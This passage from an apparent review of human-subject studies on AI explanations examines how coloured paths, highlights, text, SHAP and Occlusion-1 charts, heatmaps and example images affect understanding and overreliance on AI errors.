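The paper doesn't state the unit of these estimates, but they are almost certainly differences in log-odds, the usual scale for a yes-or-no outcome. They can't be differences between two proportions, because those never exceed 1 in size. The odds of overreliance are the chance of accepting a wrong suggestion divided by the chance of rejecting it. A difference of −1.63 in log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^{-1.63}$, or about 0.2.

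Somebody with a 50% chance of accepting a particular wrong suggestion with written directions has odds of 1. The coloured path would reduce those odds to about 0.2, a chance of about 16%. Somebody who started at 80% would drop to about 44%. The intervals are wide, however. In medium mazes, the coloured path could have cut the odds by anywhere from 43% to 94%.

The researchers did not assign people to the two formats at random, which weakens the comparison. They reused the coloured-path group from their first experiment and recruited the other group later. Both groups came from the same platform under the same rules, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

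The first experiment compared coloured paths with a bare suggestion. The coloured paths reduced overreliance by 1.74 in hard mazes, again probably in log-odds, but made no clear difference in easy and medium mazes. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found no difference between written directions and a bare suggestion at any maze size. The results for medium mazes are less clear, because coloured paths did better than directions there but neither differed clearly from a bare suggestion.

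Vasconcelos and colleagues also made errors easier to see. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The test was small and exploratory, but it shows that overreliance can fall to zero when an error is obvious enough.

In another experiment, with 114 people, paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze reduced the odds of overreliance by about 60%.

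The last experiment measured how much pay participants would give up for an explanation. They chose between solving a maze with an unexplained suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. After each choice, the experiment adjusted the smaller payment toward the amount at which the participant would find the two options equally appealing. Participants gave up about 19 more credits for a coloured path than for written directions, a difference of only about 2 cents but nearly a fifth of the 100-credit payment.

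These results fit the account well, but a coloured path through a maze proves that the exit is right if it reaches that exit without crossing a wall. A heatmap of an X-ray doesn't prove a diagnosis, because a bright patch over the left lung is compatible with pneumonia and with many other things. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that highlights in image and language tasks give incomplete information, and they leave open whether their results apply to those tasks.

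Before the maze experiments, the researchers tried questions about Wikipedia passages, with the answer highlighted in the text. They saw no large effects and stopped early. Many participants wrote that they had skimmed or searched the text, even when it ran to five paragraphs, so the researchers concluded that the answers had been easy to check all along. That may be right, but they reached this conclusion after seeing the result. If researchers don't measure the effort of checking separately, they can account for any failed experiment by saying that the explanation didn't reduce that effort enough.

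### Highlights and text for reading questions

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, used a task closer to what people do with language models. BERT, a language model from 2018, answered questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages that always contain the answer. Participants saw the passage, BERT's answer and sometimes an explanation, and judged whether the answer was right.

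In the first stage, 40 participants answered questions and explained their answers, producing 74 sets of highlights and 82 texts. Participants could write anything, but 60 of the texts were very similar to highlights because they just copied the passage, paraphrased it or pointed to the relevant sentence. Only six clarified something or said why a tempting alternative was wrong. For example, in answering a question about the highest school fees for pupils who don't board, one participant explained that the larger figure of £27,000 was for boarders.

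Two feature attribution techniques supplied the machine highlights. Integrated gradients starts from an empty input $x'$ and moves in small steps to the real input $x$. At each step it measures how strongly the model's output $F$ responds to each part of the input, and it adds up these responses:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

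Suppose a toy model multiplies two numbers. The real input is 2 and 3, and the empty input is 0 and 0. Each number gets a score of 3, and the scores add up to the model's output of 6. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real and empty inputs, which is one reason people like the technique.

Conservative LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) works backwards from the model's output. It divides the output among the units of the layer below, then repeats this until it reaches the words. The total should stay the same at every layer, but parts of modern language models change it, and the conservative version corrects this. Pafla and colleagues showed only the 15 highest-scoring words from each technique, because people had highlighted about 15 words on average.

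ChatGPT wrote the machine texts. The researchers gave it the passage, the question and BERT's answer, and told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. ChatGPT had no information about how BERT reached its answer, so these texts justify the answer without explaining how BERT produced it.

A new group of 136 people then judged eight answers each, four right and four wrong. Each person saw one kind of explanation or none, and the researchers told everyone that all of it came from an AI. The highlight groups and the text groups had different questions, so each kind of explanation needs comparing with the no-explanation group that had the same questions:

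| Questions | Explanation | Correct judgements | Difference from no explanation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight set | None | 95 of 120 | – |
| | Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 | +1.7 |
| | Conservative LRP | 87 of 120 | −6.7 |
| | Human highlights | 92 of 128 | −7.3 |
| | Only the answer highlighted | 86 of 120 | −7.5 |
| Text set | None | 87 of 120 | – |
| | Human explanations | 92 of 120 | +4.2 |
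| | ChatGPT | 81 of 120 | −5.0 |
| | Sentences from the passage | 81 of 120 | −5.0 |

None of the differences between kinds of explanation were statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the explanations were equally good. Each group had only 15 or 16 people, who together judged about 60 wrong answers. By the standard formula, a study needs nearly 400 independent decisions per group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in acceptance from 50% to 40%. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to detect effects of the size typical in this field.

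Whether participants accepted an answer depended most on whether the AI was right. Across all groups, they accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones, even though the passage that showed the error was on the screen and less than 200 words long.

### How a helpful explanation can lower performance

The dilemma in the title is that a good explanation for a wrong answer can make people accept it. In one example, the question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", but the correct answer was "Khagan". According to the passage, he was posthumously declared the founder of that dynasty, and the highlights marked those words. A reader who looks only at the highlights sees that "posthumously" matches the question and has good reason to accept the answer, but would have to read the whole sentence to find the real title.

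Participants rated human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than integrated gradients on a five-point scale. But people shown the human highlights made fewer correct judgements, and those shown integrated gradients took longer to decide. Pafla and colleagues suggest that the poor highlights from integrated gradients made people examine the answers more carefully. This is plausible, but people with no explanation did about as well as people with integrated gradients, so perhaps those highlights were too scattered to mislead anyone.

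The other evidence for the dilemma is correlational. People who trusted the AI more made fewer correct judgements (a correlation of −0.38), and so did people who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). The study's design accounts for part of this. Nearly everyone accepted the right answers, so scores depended mostly on how many wrong answers people rejected, and people who trusted the AI more rejected fewer. Half of the answers were wrong, so trust lowered scores unusually sharply.

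Some groups also saw different wrong answers, because human explanations were paired with a human's wrong answer and machine explanations with BERT's. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, whatever the explanation. The Genghis Khan case illustrates how the dilemma can arise, but the experiment doesn't show how often it does.

### How readers misread word highlights

Highlights look easy to read, because a darker shade means the word mattered more to the model. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read them that way. They showed each of 50 online workers 150 short review sentences with words highlighted in randomly chosen shades of red, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one of the words had been to the model. If people read only the colour, nothing else about a word should have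 affected their ratings.

Colour had by far the largest effect, so people did broadly understand the highlights. But several other things mattered too:

- Longer words seemed more important, up to about eight letters. A longer word has a larger coloured area.
- Words in longer sentences seemed less important.
- Ratings rose as participants worked through the sentences.
- A word seemed less important when other words in its sentence were darker.
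- Words with strongly positive or negative meanings seemed more important, probably because participants were partly rating what would have mattered to them.

One participant gave a full stop highlighted in red only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. If a model does rely on punctuation, a developer needs to know that, and a reader like this one would miss it.

Schuff and colleagues tested two corrections with 60 other people. The first used the earlier ratings to predict which words readers would overestimate or underestimate, and made those words lighter or darker. This removed the drift in ratings over time but replaced the word-length effect with a different one. The second replaced the colours with a bar chart that gave every word the same space, and this removed the word-length effect. Most of the other effects remained under both corrections.

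Word length affected ratings again in tests with German sentences and with real scores from integrated gradients. The other effects were less stable. Sentence length, for example, affected ratings in German but had no significant effect with integrated gradients.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) found the word-length effect again with Wikipedia sentences, both for random scores and for SHAP. It also found that the colour of one word changes how people read the word beside it. With random scores, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important, because readers treat "New York" as a unit. A dark neighbour outside the phrase had the opposite effect. With SHAP scores, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead. The format and the task were the same in both experiments, so the technique probably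 changed how people misread the highlights, although the SHAP experiment had only 36 participants.

None of this work measured decisions. A word highlighted slightly too dark probably doesn't matter to someone using highlights to find the right sentence in a passage. Such errors matter more to people who want to know what the model relied on.

### Is text harder to check or more persuasive?

Text could increase overreliance by raising the formula's $c$, the effort needed to check, or by lowering its $p$, the reader's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong. Either change would make the reader less likely to think checking is worthwhile.

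Comparing text explanations with a bare suggestion helps show whether the effort of checking is all that matters. Readers who find a text too hard to check can ignore it and treat the suggestion as if it had come alone. If effort were the only factor, text might fail to help, but it shouldn't cause more overreliance than no explanation. The results for written directions in the hard mazes fit this account. The skin disease study published in August 2026 contradicts it, because lay people did worse on the AI's errors with a language model's text than with the prediction alone. The text seems to have made the wrong predictions more believable, though people may instead have spent their effort on reading rather than looking closely at the mole.

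In an experiment by Pafla and colleagues, participants trusted ChatGPT's fluent explanations less than sentences from the passage, and they correctly judged the same number of answers with either. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT's explanations were too long.

In the X-ray study, adding a heatmap to the text reduced overreliance, which fits both accounts. The heatmap may have lowered $c$, but a heatmap that highlights the wrong place also raises $p$ by making the AI look less reliable.

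Both effects are probably real, and which one matters more may depend on whether the user can check the AI's output at all. Anyone can check a path through a maze, but a lay person can't verify a claim about a mole, however clearly the AI presents it, and has to decide based on how believable the claim seems. If that's right, explanations that are easier to check will help doctors more than patients.

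Some recent systems are designed to make answers easy to check. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that answers questions about scanned documents. The model first draws a box around the part of the page that should contain the answer, then reads the answer from that part alone. If the box is in the wrong place, the user can see it. In a user test, 17 participants reliably told right answers from wrong ones. But the design seems to reduce accuracy. On one collection of documents, the model was right 61% of the time, against 80% for a model without explanations, although that model also received the pages in finer detail.

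### An experiment that would separate them

A better test would independently vary how much effort checking takes and how persuasive the text is. Suppose participants answer questions about long contracts with the help of an AI. One question is how much notice a tenant must give. The AI's answer is 30 days, with a citation to clause 14, but that clause is about the landlord, and the tenant must give 60 days.

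Half of the participants would see a plain statement, "Clause 14 gives a notice period of 30 days." The other half would see the same claim in confident prose of about the same length, such as "Clause 14 clearly settles this at 30 days." Both texts would link to the contract. For half of each group, the link would open at clause 14. For the others, it would open on page 1, and they would have to find the clause themselves. The links should look identical, because links may make a text seem more trustworthy even if nobody clicks on them.

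These invented figures show how often people might accept wrong answers under each explanation:

| Text | Link opens at | Only cost matters | Only persuasion matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Clause 14 | 25% | 35% | 20% |
| Plain | Page 1 | 50% | 35% | 45% |
| Confident | Clause 14 | 25% | 55% | 25% |
| Confident | Page 1 | 50% | 55% | 65% |

In the last column, most of the harm from confident prose occurs when checking takes a lot of effort. This follows from the formula, because when the effort of checking, $c$, is close to zero, checking is worthwhile even for someone who thinks the AI is almost certainly right. Designers could therefore improve the links to make checking easier, without changing the tone of the text.

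Another group should see the plain or the confident text with no access to the contract. This group can't check the answers, so if they accept more wrong ones with the confident text, the effort of checking can't be the reason. The researchers should also record who opens the link and how long they spend on the contract, to measure the effort of checking directly.

Varying the reward, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did, wouldn't show whether people skipped checking because it was tedious or because the text had convinced them. A larger reward $B$ makes checking more worthwhile in both cases.

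## Cancer risk explained by charts and by sentences

The maze experiments could compare formats because the coloured paths and the written directions had the same content. Rago and colleagues tried to make the same kind of comparison with feature attributions in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024, revised 2025). They used QCancer, a statistical tool that estimates the risk of various cancers from facts such as age, weight, smoking and symptoms. Participants read about fictitious patients, saw QCancer's estimate of each patient's risk of stomach or gullet cancer, and received an explanation of the estimate as a chart or in sentences.

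The researchers also varied the technique, using SHAP values in some explanations and values from a simpler technique called Occlusion-1 in others. The two can give very different numbers for the same patient, and Occlusion-1 values are much easier to put into words.

### How the two techniques divide up a risk

Both techniques compare the patient with a baseline patient, who in this study was 40 years old, had a body mass index (BMI) of 25 and had no symptoms such as loss of appetite. The predicted risk is $r(S)$ when the factors in the set $S$ have the patient's values and all other factors have baseline values. If $F$ is the set of all factors, $r(F)$ is the patient's own predicted risk.

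Occlusion-1 changes one factor back to its baseline value, leaves the others alone, and records how far the predicted risk falls:

$$o_i=r(F)-r(F\setminus\{i\})$$

SHAP measures the effect of a factor in every possible combination of the other factors and takes a weighted average. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *Quality Without Usefulness*, which in the notation used here is:

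$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[r(S\cup\{i\})-r(S)\big]$$

The baseline patient can be turned into the real one by changing the factors one at a time, in random order. The fraction is the chance that exactly the factors in $S$ change before factor $i$.

Take an invented patient with two risk factors, A and B:

| Factors present | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
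| Neither (baseline) | 2% |
| A only | 6% |
| B only | 5% |
| A and B | 15% |

In Occlusion-1, removing A lowers the risk from 15% to 5%, so A gets 10 points. Removing B lowers it from 15% to 6%, so B gets 9. In SHAP, A adds 4 points if it is added first (from 2% to 6%) and 10 if it is added second (from 5% to 15%), for an average of 7. B adds 3 points if it is added first and 9 if it is added second, for an average of 6.

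The SHAP values sum to 13 percentage points, which equals the rise in the patient's risk from 2% to 15%. The Occlusion-1 values sum to 19. A alone adds 4 points and B alone adds 3, so the remaining 6 points occur only when A and B are both present. Occlusion-1 counts those 6 points once for A and again for B, whereas SHAP assigns 3 to each.

Occlusion-1 values can also sum to less than the total rise in risk. If A alone or B alone raised the risk from 2% to 10%, and both together raised it to 11%, removing either factor would lower the risk by only 1 point. The Occlusion-1 values would then sum to 2 points, although the two factors together raised the risk by 9. SHAP would give each factor 4.5 points.

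### Why Occlusion-1 is easier to put into words

An Occlusion-1 value is the change in predicted risk when one factor is removed, which a patient might well ask about. It can be put in a short sentence that is true of the model, such as "Without factor A, your predicted risk would be 10 points lower." Each such sentence is correct by itself, but a patient could still go wrong by adding the values up, since subtracting a total of 19 points from a 15% risk gives a negative risk.

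The obvious way to put a SHAP value into words is "Factor A added 7 points to your predicted risk." The risk without A would be 5%, but most readers would probably conclude from this sentence that it would be 8%. To be accurate, a writer would have to explain that 7 is an average over the orders in which the factors could be added. That average covers two comparisons for each factor when there are two factors, and 512 when there are ten.

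Rago and colleagues therefore tested SHAP only as a chart:

| | Chart | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Tested | Not tested |
| Occlusion-1 | Tested | Tested |

The researchers considered writing simplified SHAP sentences but thought these might misrepresent SHAP and make the test unfair. This worry is reasonable, but it applies to the charts too, since a bar labelled 7 is as easy to misread as a sentence containing the same number. The SHAP charts had a caption describing the percentages as an indicative importance aggregated over various combinations of the other factors' values. The researchers could have put the same caption above a list of sentences giving the SHAP values, which would have been only as vague as the charts.

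The study presented SHAP explanations only as charts, so it can't show whether a benefit of text found with Occlusion-1 carries over to SHAP. Participants said they understood Occlusion-1 better than SHAP overall, but this comparison is hard to interpret because some of the Occlusion-1 explanations were sentences.

### Who took part and what they saw

The researchers gave the same survey to two groups. The first was 94 members of the public from the online platform Prolific, after the researchers excluded five who had failed every attention check. The second was 69 medical students at UK universities, with an average age of 22. Very few people in either group had ever used a medical AI tool.

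Each participant saw four patients, two with SHAP charts and two with Occlusion-1 explanations. Half of the participants got the Occlusion-1 explanations as charts and the other half as sentences.

The Occlusion-1 charts and sentences had the same caption and numbers, which makes this a cleaner comparison of formats than most. The sentences were a plain list. One line stated that a patient's BMI of 30.643 had decreased the risk by 2.164% relative to a BMI of 25. The sentences had none of the assertive tone or hedging of the texts in the X-ray study, so any advantage is unlikely to come from persuasive writing. They also weren't very good, because three decimal places are too many and a reader could take "2.164%" to mean either percentage points or a share of the risk.

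Rago and colleagues chose the public to represent patients and the students to represent healthcare practitioners, but they asked everyone to look at the cases as if they were the patient's doctor. People reading about their own cancer risk may pay more attention, or may be too worried to study a chart, but this survey can't show whether either is true.

### Self-reported understanding

After each explanation, participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they thought they had understood it. The averages were:

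| | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

Among the public, the sentences scored about a point higher on the 10-point scale than charts of the same values (estimated difference b = 1.06, p = .030). The two charts scored almost the same, although they showed different techniques.

Among the students, the format made no detectable difference to the ratings of Occlusion-1 (b = −0.09, p = .841). Students rated both Occlusion-1 formats above the SHAP chart.

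### Trust

Participants also rated how much they would trust the explanation. The public gave the Occlusion-1 sentences 5.41 on average, the Occlusion-1 charts 5.06 and the SHAP charts 4.82. The students rated the Occlusion-1 charts highest, at 6.03, and gave the sentences 5.66. The difference between the Occlusion-1 charts and sentences was not significant in either group.

Taking both formats together, participants trusted Occlusion-1 more than SHAP, by 0.44 points among the public and 0.38 among the students. Both differences were significant.

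The question was about trust in the explanation, and no part of the survey asked participants to make a decision or revealed whether a patient had cancer. So the ratings can't show whether either format leads to overreliance. Rago and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people's self-reported understanding of explanations did not correlate with how the explanations affected their behaviour.

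### Recognising what the percentages mean

Apart from the attention check, only one test of comprehension had right answers. Participants chose among four descriptions of what a factor's percentage meant. For Occlusion-1, the correct description was the change in predicted risk when the factor goes back to its baseline value, and for SHAP it was a representative importance based on different configurations of the other factors. The other two descriptions were wrong for both techniques, including the tempting idea that the percentage is the factor's share of the risk.

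Guessing would give 25% correct answers. Only the medical students judging Occlusion-1 scored reliably above that, and the model's estimate for them was only about 39%. Neither group was significantly better at recognising the Occlusion-1 definition than the SHAP one (p = .566 for the public and p = .359 for the students).

This is a poor result, because the meaning was in the caption one page earlier. Participants did use the explanations, as 72% of the public and 86% of the students correctly named the most important factor for at least three of the four patients. They could find the largest number without knowing what it measured.

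Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the test may have been too hard. Every participant saw both techniques, so the correct answer to the same question changed during the survey. Anyone who assumed the percentages always meant the same thing could get at most half of the answers right.

The researchers also combined the Occlusion-1 charts and sentences when they analysed this test, because both formats have the same definition. That makes sense for comparing techniques, but readers might learn the definition more easily from one format than the other. The analysis therefore cannot show whether people understood the sentences better or only felt that they did.

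### Does text explain the preference?

Rago and colleagues conclude that the preference for Occlusion-1 may come entirely from a preference for text. Their main reason is that only the sentences, and not the Occlusion-1 charts, scored significantly above the SHAP charts for understanding in both groups. But one difference can be significant and another not when the two are nearly the same size, so the sizes matter more. This table gives each format's advantage over the SHAP chart in points, with 95% confidence intervals:

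| | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, public | 0.04 (−0.37 to 0.45) | 0.80 (0.42 to 1.19) |
| Understanding, students | 0.51 (−0.07 to 1.09) | 0.67 (0.18 to 1.16) |
| Trust, public | 0.39 (−0.03 to 0.80) | 0.46 (0.12 to 0.81) |
| Trust, students | 0.57 (0.04 to 1.10) | 0.23 (−0.25 to 0.71) |

The claim fits the first row well. Changing the technique but not the format barely improved the public's understanding ratings, and nearly all of the advantage came from the sentences.

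The students' understanding ratings rose by about half a point with the Occlusion-1 chart and only slightly more with the sentences, so most of their preference seems to come from the technique. Their trust rose more with the chart than with the sentences, while the public's trust rose about equally with both.

The comparison of Occlusion-1 charts with sentences is also weakened because different people rated the two formats, and some people give higher ratings in general. Everyone also rated SHAP charts, so each half's ratings of those can serve as a baseline. For the public, the sentences' advantage over SHAP charts was 0.76 points larger than the Occlusion-1 charts' advantage. A rough calculation from the intervals in the table gives a 95% range of 0.2 to 1.3, so the public's higher ratings for sentences remain after this adjustment.

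For the students, the same calculation gives 0.16 points, with a range from −0.6 to 0.9. That range includes both no benefit from text and a benefit as large as the public's. Medical students may well be more comfortable with charts than the public is, but 69 students are too few to establish that the two groups differ.

### SHAP values in words

Since then, several systems have used large language models to turn SHAP values into prose. XAIstories, a 2025 system by Martens and colleagues, comes closest to the missing combination. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), general users found its narratives more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. Their objective understanding of the model's reasoning also tended to improve greatly with narratives instead of the raw output, but how often they agreed with the AI did not change.

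Presenting SHAP values in words can apparently help, which Rago and colleagues had doubted. But a narrative can contain information that isn't in the SHAP values. If the values show that age raised a patient's risk, a language model can add that cancer becomes more common with age. This may be true and helpful, but it comes from the language model's general knowledge rather than the SHAP calculation. The benefit could come from the added content as much as from the change of format.

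Other comparisons have similar problems. In *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability* (2025), participants preferred a fine-tuned chatbot's text to a SHAP chart as an explanation of a prediction about a battery's condition. Everybody saw the chart first, so they had already practised on the same prediction when they reached the text. The fixed order was supposed to minimise order effects, but it introduced one. Participants also preferred the fine-tuned chatbot to an ordinary one, so the wording mattered as well as the format.

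In *CHiRPE* (2026), clinical experts found SHAP explanations easiest to interpret when a chart of symptoms came with a narrative summary, and harder to interpret as the usual bar charts and heatmaps of single words. But the new charts grouped the values by symptom, which changed the content as well as the format, and clinicians have little use for the contribution of an isolated word.

More often, researchers have added text to a chart rather than replacing the chart with text. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a LIME or SHAP chart with a summary by ChatGPT scored highest for comprehension and the bare result scored lowest. (LIME is another feature attribution technique, which fits a simple model to the AI's behaviour around one case.) *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that generated text raised people's perceived understanding of seven kinds of explanation,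 including two kinds of SHAP chart. These results are useful to designers, who can combine text and charts, but don't show whether sentences alone would do better than a chart alone.

### Three charts of the same SHAP values

Charts also come in several formats. Rago and colleagues used charts with a bar for each factor, but SHAP software offers other designs. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared three of them in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*.

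In a bar chart, the bars for all SHAP values start from the same zero line. For the patient with factors A and B, it would have bars of length 7 and 6. In a waterfall plot, each bar starts where the last one ended, so A's bar would run from the baseline of 2% to 9%, and B's from 9% to the final 15%. A force plot puts all the factors on one horizontal line, with those that raise the prediction on one side and those that lower it on the other.

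Waterfall and force plots show values that add up to the prediction. They suit SHAP but not Occlusion-1, whose values of 10 and 9 would take the waterfall to 21% instead of the predicted 15%. The explanation technique therefore limits both the choice of charts and what writers can say in a short sentence.

The main experiment had 267 participants from Prolific, all with at least a bachelor's degree. A machine learning model predicted the prices of two houses in Boston from 12 features, such as the number of rooms and the local crime rate. Each participant saw the two houses with different kinds of chart and answered nine questions about each house. Two questions were about which features mattered most, four were about whether features had raised or lowered the price, and three were about adding up the effects of several features.

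The percentages below convert the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model into the chance that a typical participant answers correctly, averaged over the first and second house:

| Questions about | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important features | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Raising or lowering the price | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Adding up effects | 49% | 56% | 40% |

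The force plot was clearly worse than the bar chart at the simplest task, finding the most important features. It also seemed worse for adding up effects, although it is supposed to show how they combine. The waterfall plot scored 7 points higher than the bar chart on the same questions, but the difference was not significant. Collaris and colleagues had expected the more complex charts to do better.

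Practice made some difference. The force plot's disadvantage largely disappeared with the second house, perhaps because participants had already learned from a clearer chart with the first house. Participants also did slightly better with the waterfall plot than with the bar chart on the two harder kinds of question about the second house. Someone who uses these charts every day might therefore get more from a waterfall plot than a first-time reader does.

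Participants also found the force plot less informative than the bar chart. Those who found a chart more informative tended to answer more questions correctly. In the X-ray and food studies, by contrast, people preferred explanations that made them worse at catching the AI's errors. One likely reason for the difference is that Collaris and colleagues asked only about the contents of the chart, not whether the predicted price was right.

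The researchers then repeated the experiment with 279 new participants and redesigned waterfall and force plots. The waterfall plot now ran from top to bottom, and the force plot put the features that raised the price on the right, as the other charts did. Neither redesign clearly improved the results. The force plot was no longer much worse than the other charts, but the evidence that the redesign had helped it was weak.

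Collaris and colleagues recommend avoiding force plots and tentatively suggest bar charts. That seems sensible for people new to these charts, but it is uncertain why the force plot caused problems. It was the only one of the three charts laid out horizontally, so the cause may have been the layout rather than the idea of opposing forces.

Studies that compare text with graphical explanations therefore need to specify which graphic they used. Here, replacing a bar chart with a force plot lowered the chance of finding the most important features by about 10 percentage points, even though the technique and the numbers were the same. A researcher who tested sentences only against force plots could find an advantage for text that would disappear against a bar chart. Rago and colleagues compared their sentences with bar charts, which avoids this problem.

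*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six kinds of chart and also found that the kind of chart affected comprehension and trust. The charts came from several techniques, including SHAP and LIME, so the study can't separate the effect of a chart's design from the effect of the numbers it shows. Participants who understood a chart better tended to trust the model less, largely because they noticed that the model was biased. Lower trust is the right result when a clear explanation exposes a bad model, although Rago and colleagues hoped for explanations that score well on both understanding and trust.

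In the experiments of Collaris and colleagues, participants who said they were familiar with charts did no better with any particular design, and those who knew more about AI did slightly worse overall. This is weak evidence against the idea that medical students got more from the Occlusion-1 charts because they were used to charts. But the experiments tested only graduates and relied on self-reported skills, so the sample probably included few people who struggle with charts of any kind.

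One mistake was common with all three charts. When asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased, 91% of participants answered that it would rise or fall. The correct answer was "You cannot tell," because a SHAP value shows how much the feature's current value contributed, and the model might respond to a higher value in either direction. Collaris and colleagues suspect that many participants used common sense, for example that more crime makes houses cheaper, and assumed that the model worked the same way.

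Such a mistake could harm patients. The patient whose BMI of 30.643 "decreased" the risk of cancer might decide not to lose weight, although QCancer reflects patterns in patient records and doesn't predict what losing weight would do. Rago and colleagues left out SHAP sentences because people might misread them, but people misread SHAP charts too. An Occlusion-1 sentence correctly states what the model would predict at the baseline BMI, though a patient could still mistake that for medical advice.

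## Heatmaps compared with example images

The bar chart and the force plot showed the same SHAP values, whereas a heatmap and a row of similar photographs differ in both technique and format. Comparing them is still useful in practice because developers of image classifiers can show users either one. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested both with 320 online workers. Similar photographs gave the best results on general images of objects and animals, but nearly the worst on dog breeds.

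### Accepting or rejecting a label

The AI was ResNet-34, a convolutional network that correctly labels about 73% of photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Participants saw a photograph, the network's label and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. One group of 161 people judged ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and another group of 159 judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Before each question, everyone saw a short definition of the label and three random photographs from that category.

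Some participants got no explanation. The others got one of four, and kept the same kind throughout:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the label the highest score
- a heatmap from salient-object detection, in which a separate network highlights the main object in the photograph
- the three "nearest neighbours", which are the training photographs that ResNet-34 represents most similarly to the input, chosen only from the category it had predicted

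This table gives the average percentage of correct judgements:

| | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Salient-object detection | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, neighbours did significantly better than Grad-CAM and salient-object detection, but the paper reports no significant advantage over the confidence score alone. On dog breeds, neighbours and extremal perturbation both did significantly worse than the confidence score alone. Each group had only about 30 people, and five groups allow ten comparisons per task, so some of these differences could be chance.

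The choice of images also affects how to interpret the table. The network had labelled a third of them correctly and a third incorrectly, all unaltered photographs. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the network fail. They changed no pixel's brightness by more than about 6% of the full range, so a bee eater still looked like one to a person, even though the network labelled it a lorikeet.

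About two-thirds of the labels were therefore wrong. Someone who rejected every label without looking would have scored about 67%, higher than any of the averages for dog breeds.

### A heatmap that ignores the classifier

Salient-object detection serves as a control because it draws users' attention to the main object without using the classifier. A Grad-CAM heatmap might help users by showing what the classifier relied on, or simply by drawing their attention to the same object. If Grad-CAM's information about the classifier helped people judge its labels, Grad-CAM should have done better than salient-object detection.

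The two scored within about half a point of each other on ImageNet and about a point on dog breeds. Grad-CAM may still have been faithful to the network, but that didn't measurably help people judge the labels. Nguyen and colleagues observe that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right. For example, a red patch over a bird fits "lorikeet" and "bee eater" equally well.

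However, people who saw the control, salient-object heatmaps, rejected labels more often than other participants, which raised their accuracy on the network's errors. Because most labels in the test were wrong, this probably made the control look slightly better than it was.

In forward simulation, this kind of control did harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier experiment, in which some people trained with heatmaps of whatever stands out visually, computed without the classifier. They predicted the classifier's decisions less well than people who had trained with no explanation, probably because such maps mislead anyone trying to learn how the classifier works. The maps are less of a problem for someone who only wants to know whether the bird is a lorikeet.

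### Why neighbours helped on one task and hurt on the other

When the network mistook the bee eater for a lorikeet, the image's three neighbours were all lorikeets, with a blue and orange pattern that bee eaters don't have. Most people can see that difference without knowing either bird. Neighbours could also help people confirm a correct label. In one photograph, other objects partly hid some African hunting dogs, and the neighbours were clear close-ups that people could compare it with.

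All participants had already seen three random photographs of the predicted category, so the advantage on ImageNet probably came from the neighbours' similarity to the input rather than from simply seeing examples.

Example images can mislead users when dog breeds look alike. If the network labels a Gordon setter as a Bernese mountain dog, the example images show the mountain dogs that look most like this setter. A dog breeder might spot the difference, but to most people three similar black and tan dogs look like good evidence for the label. On the adversarial dog images, participants did best with the confidence score alone, and every kind of explanation tended to make them accept more wrong labels.

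The ranking for dogs also depends on the mix of images. Nguyen and colleagues recalculated the scores without the adversarial images and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs in the collection. The network labels about 71% of the dog photographs correctly with high confidence, so most labels were now right. People shown neighbours scored 82.88%, the best result of any group and higher than the 81.14% from a simple rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence score. People shown heatmaps or the confidence score alone did worse than the rule.

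Neighbours therefore ranked second to last for dogs in one calculation and first in the other, probably because people shown neighbours accepted more labels. Accepting more labels helps when most are right but hurts when two-thirds are wrong.

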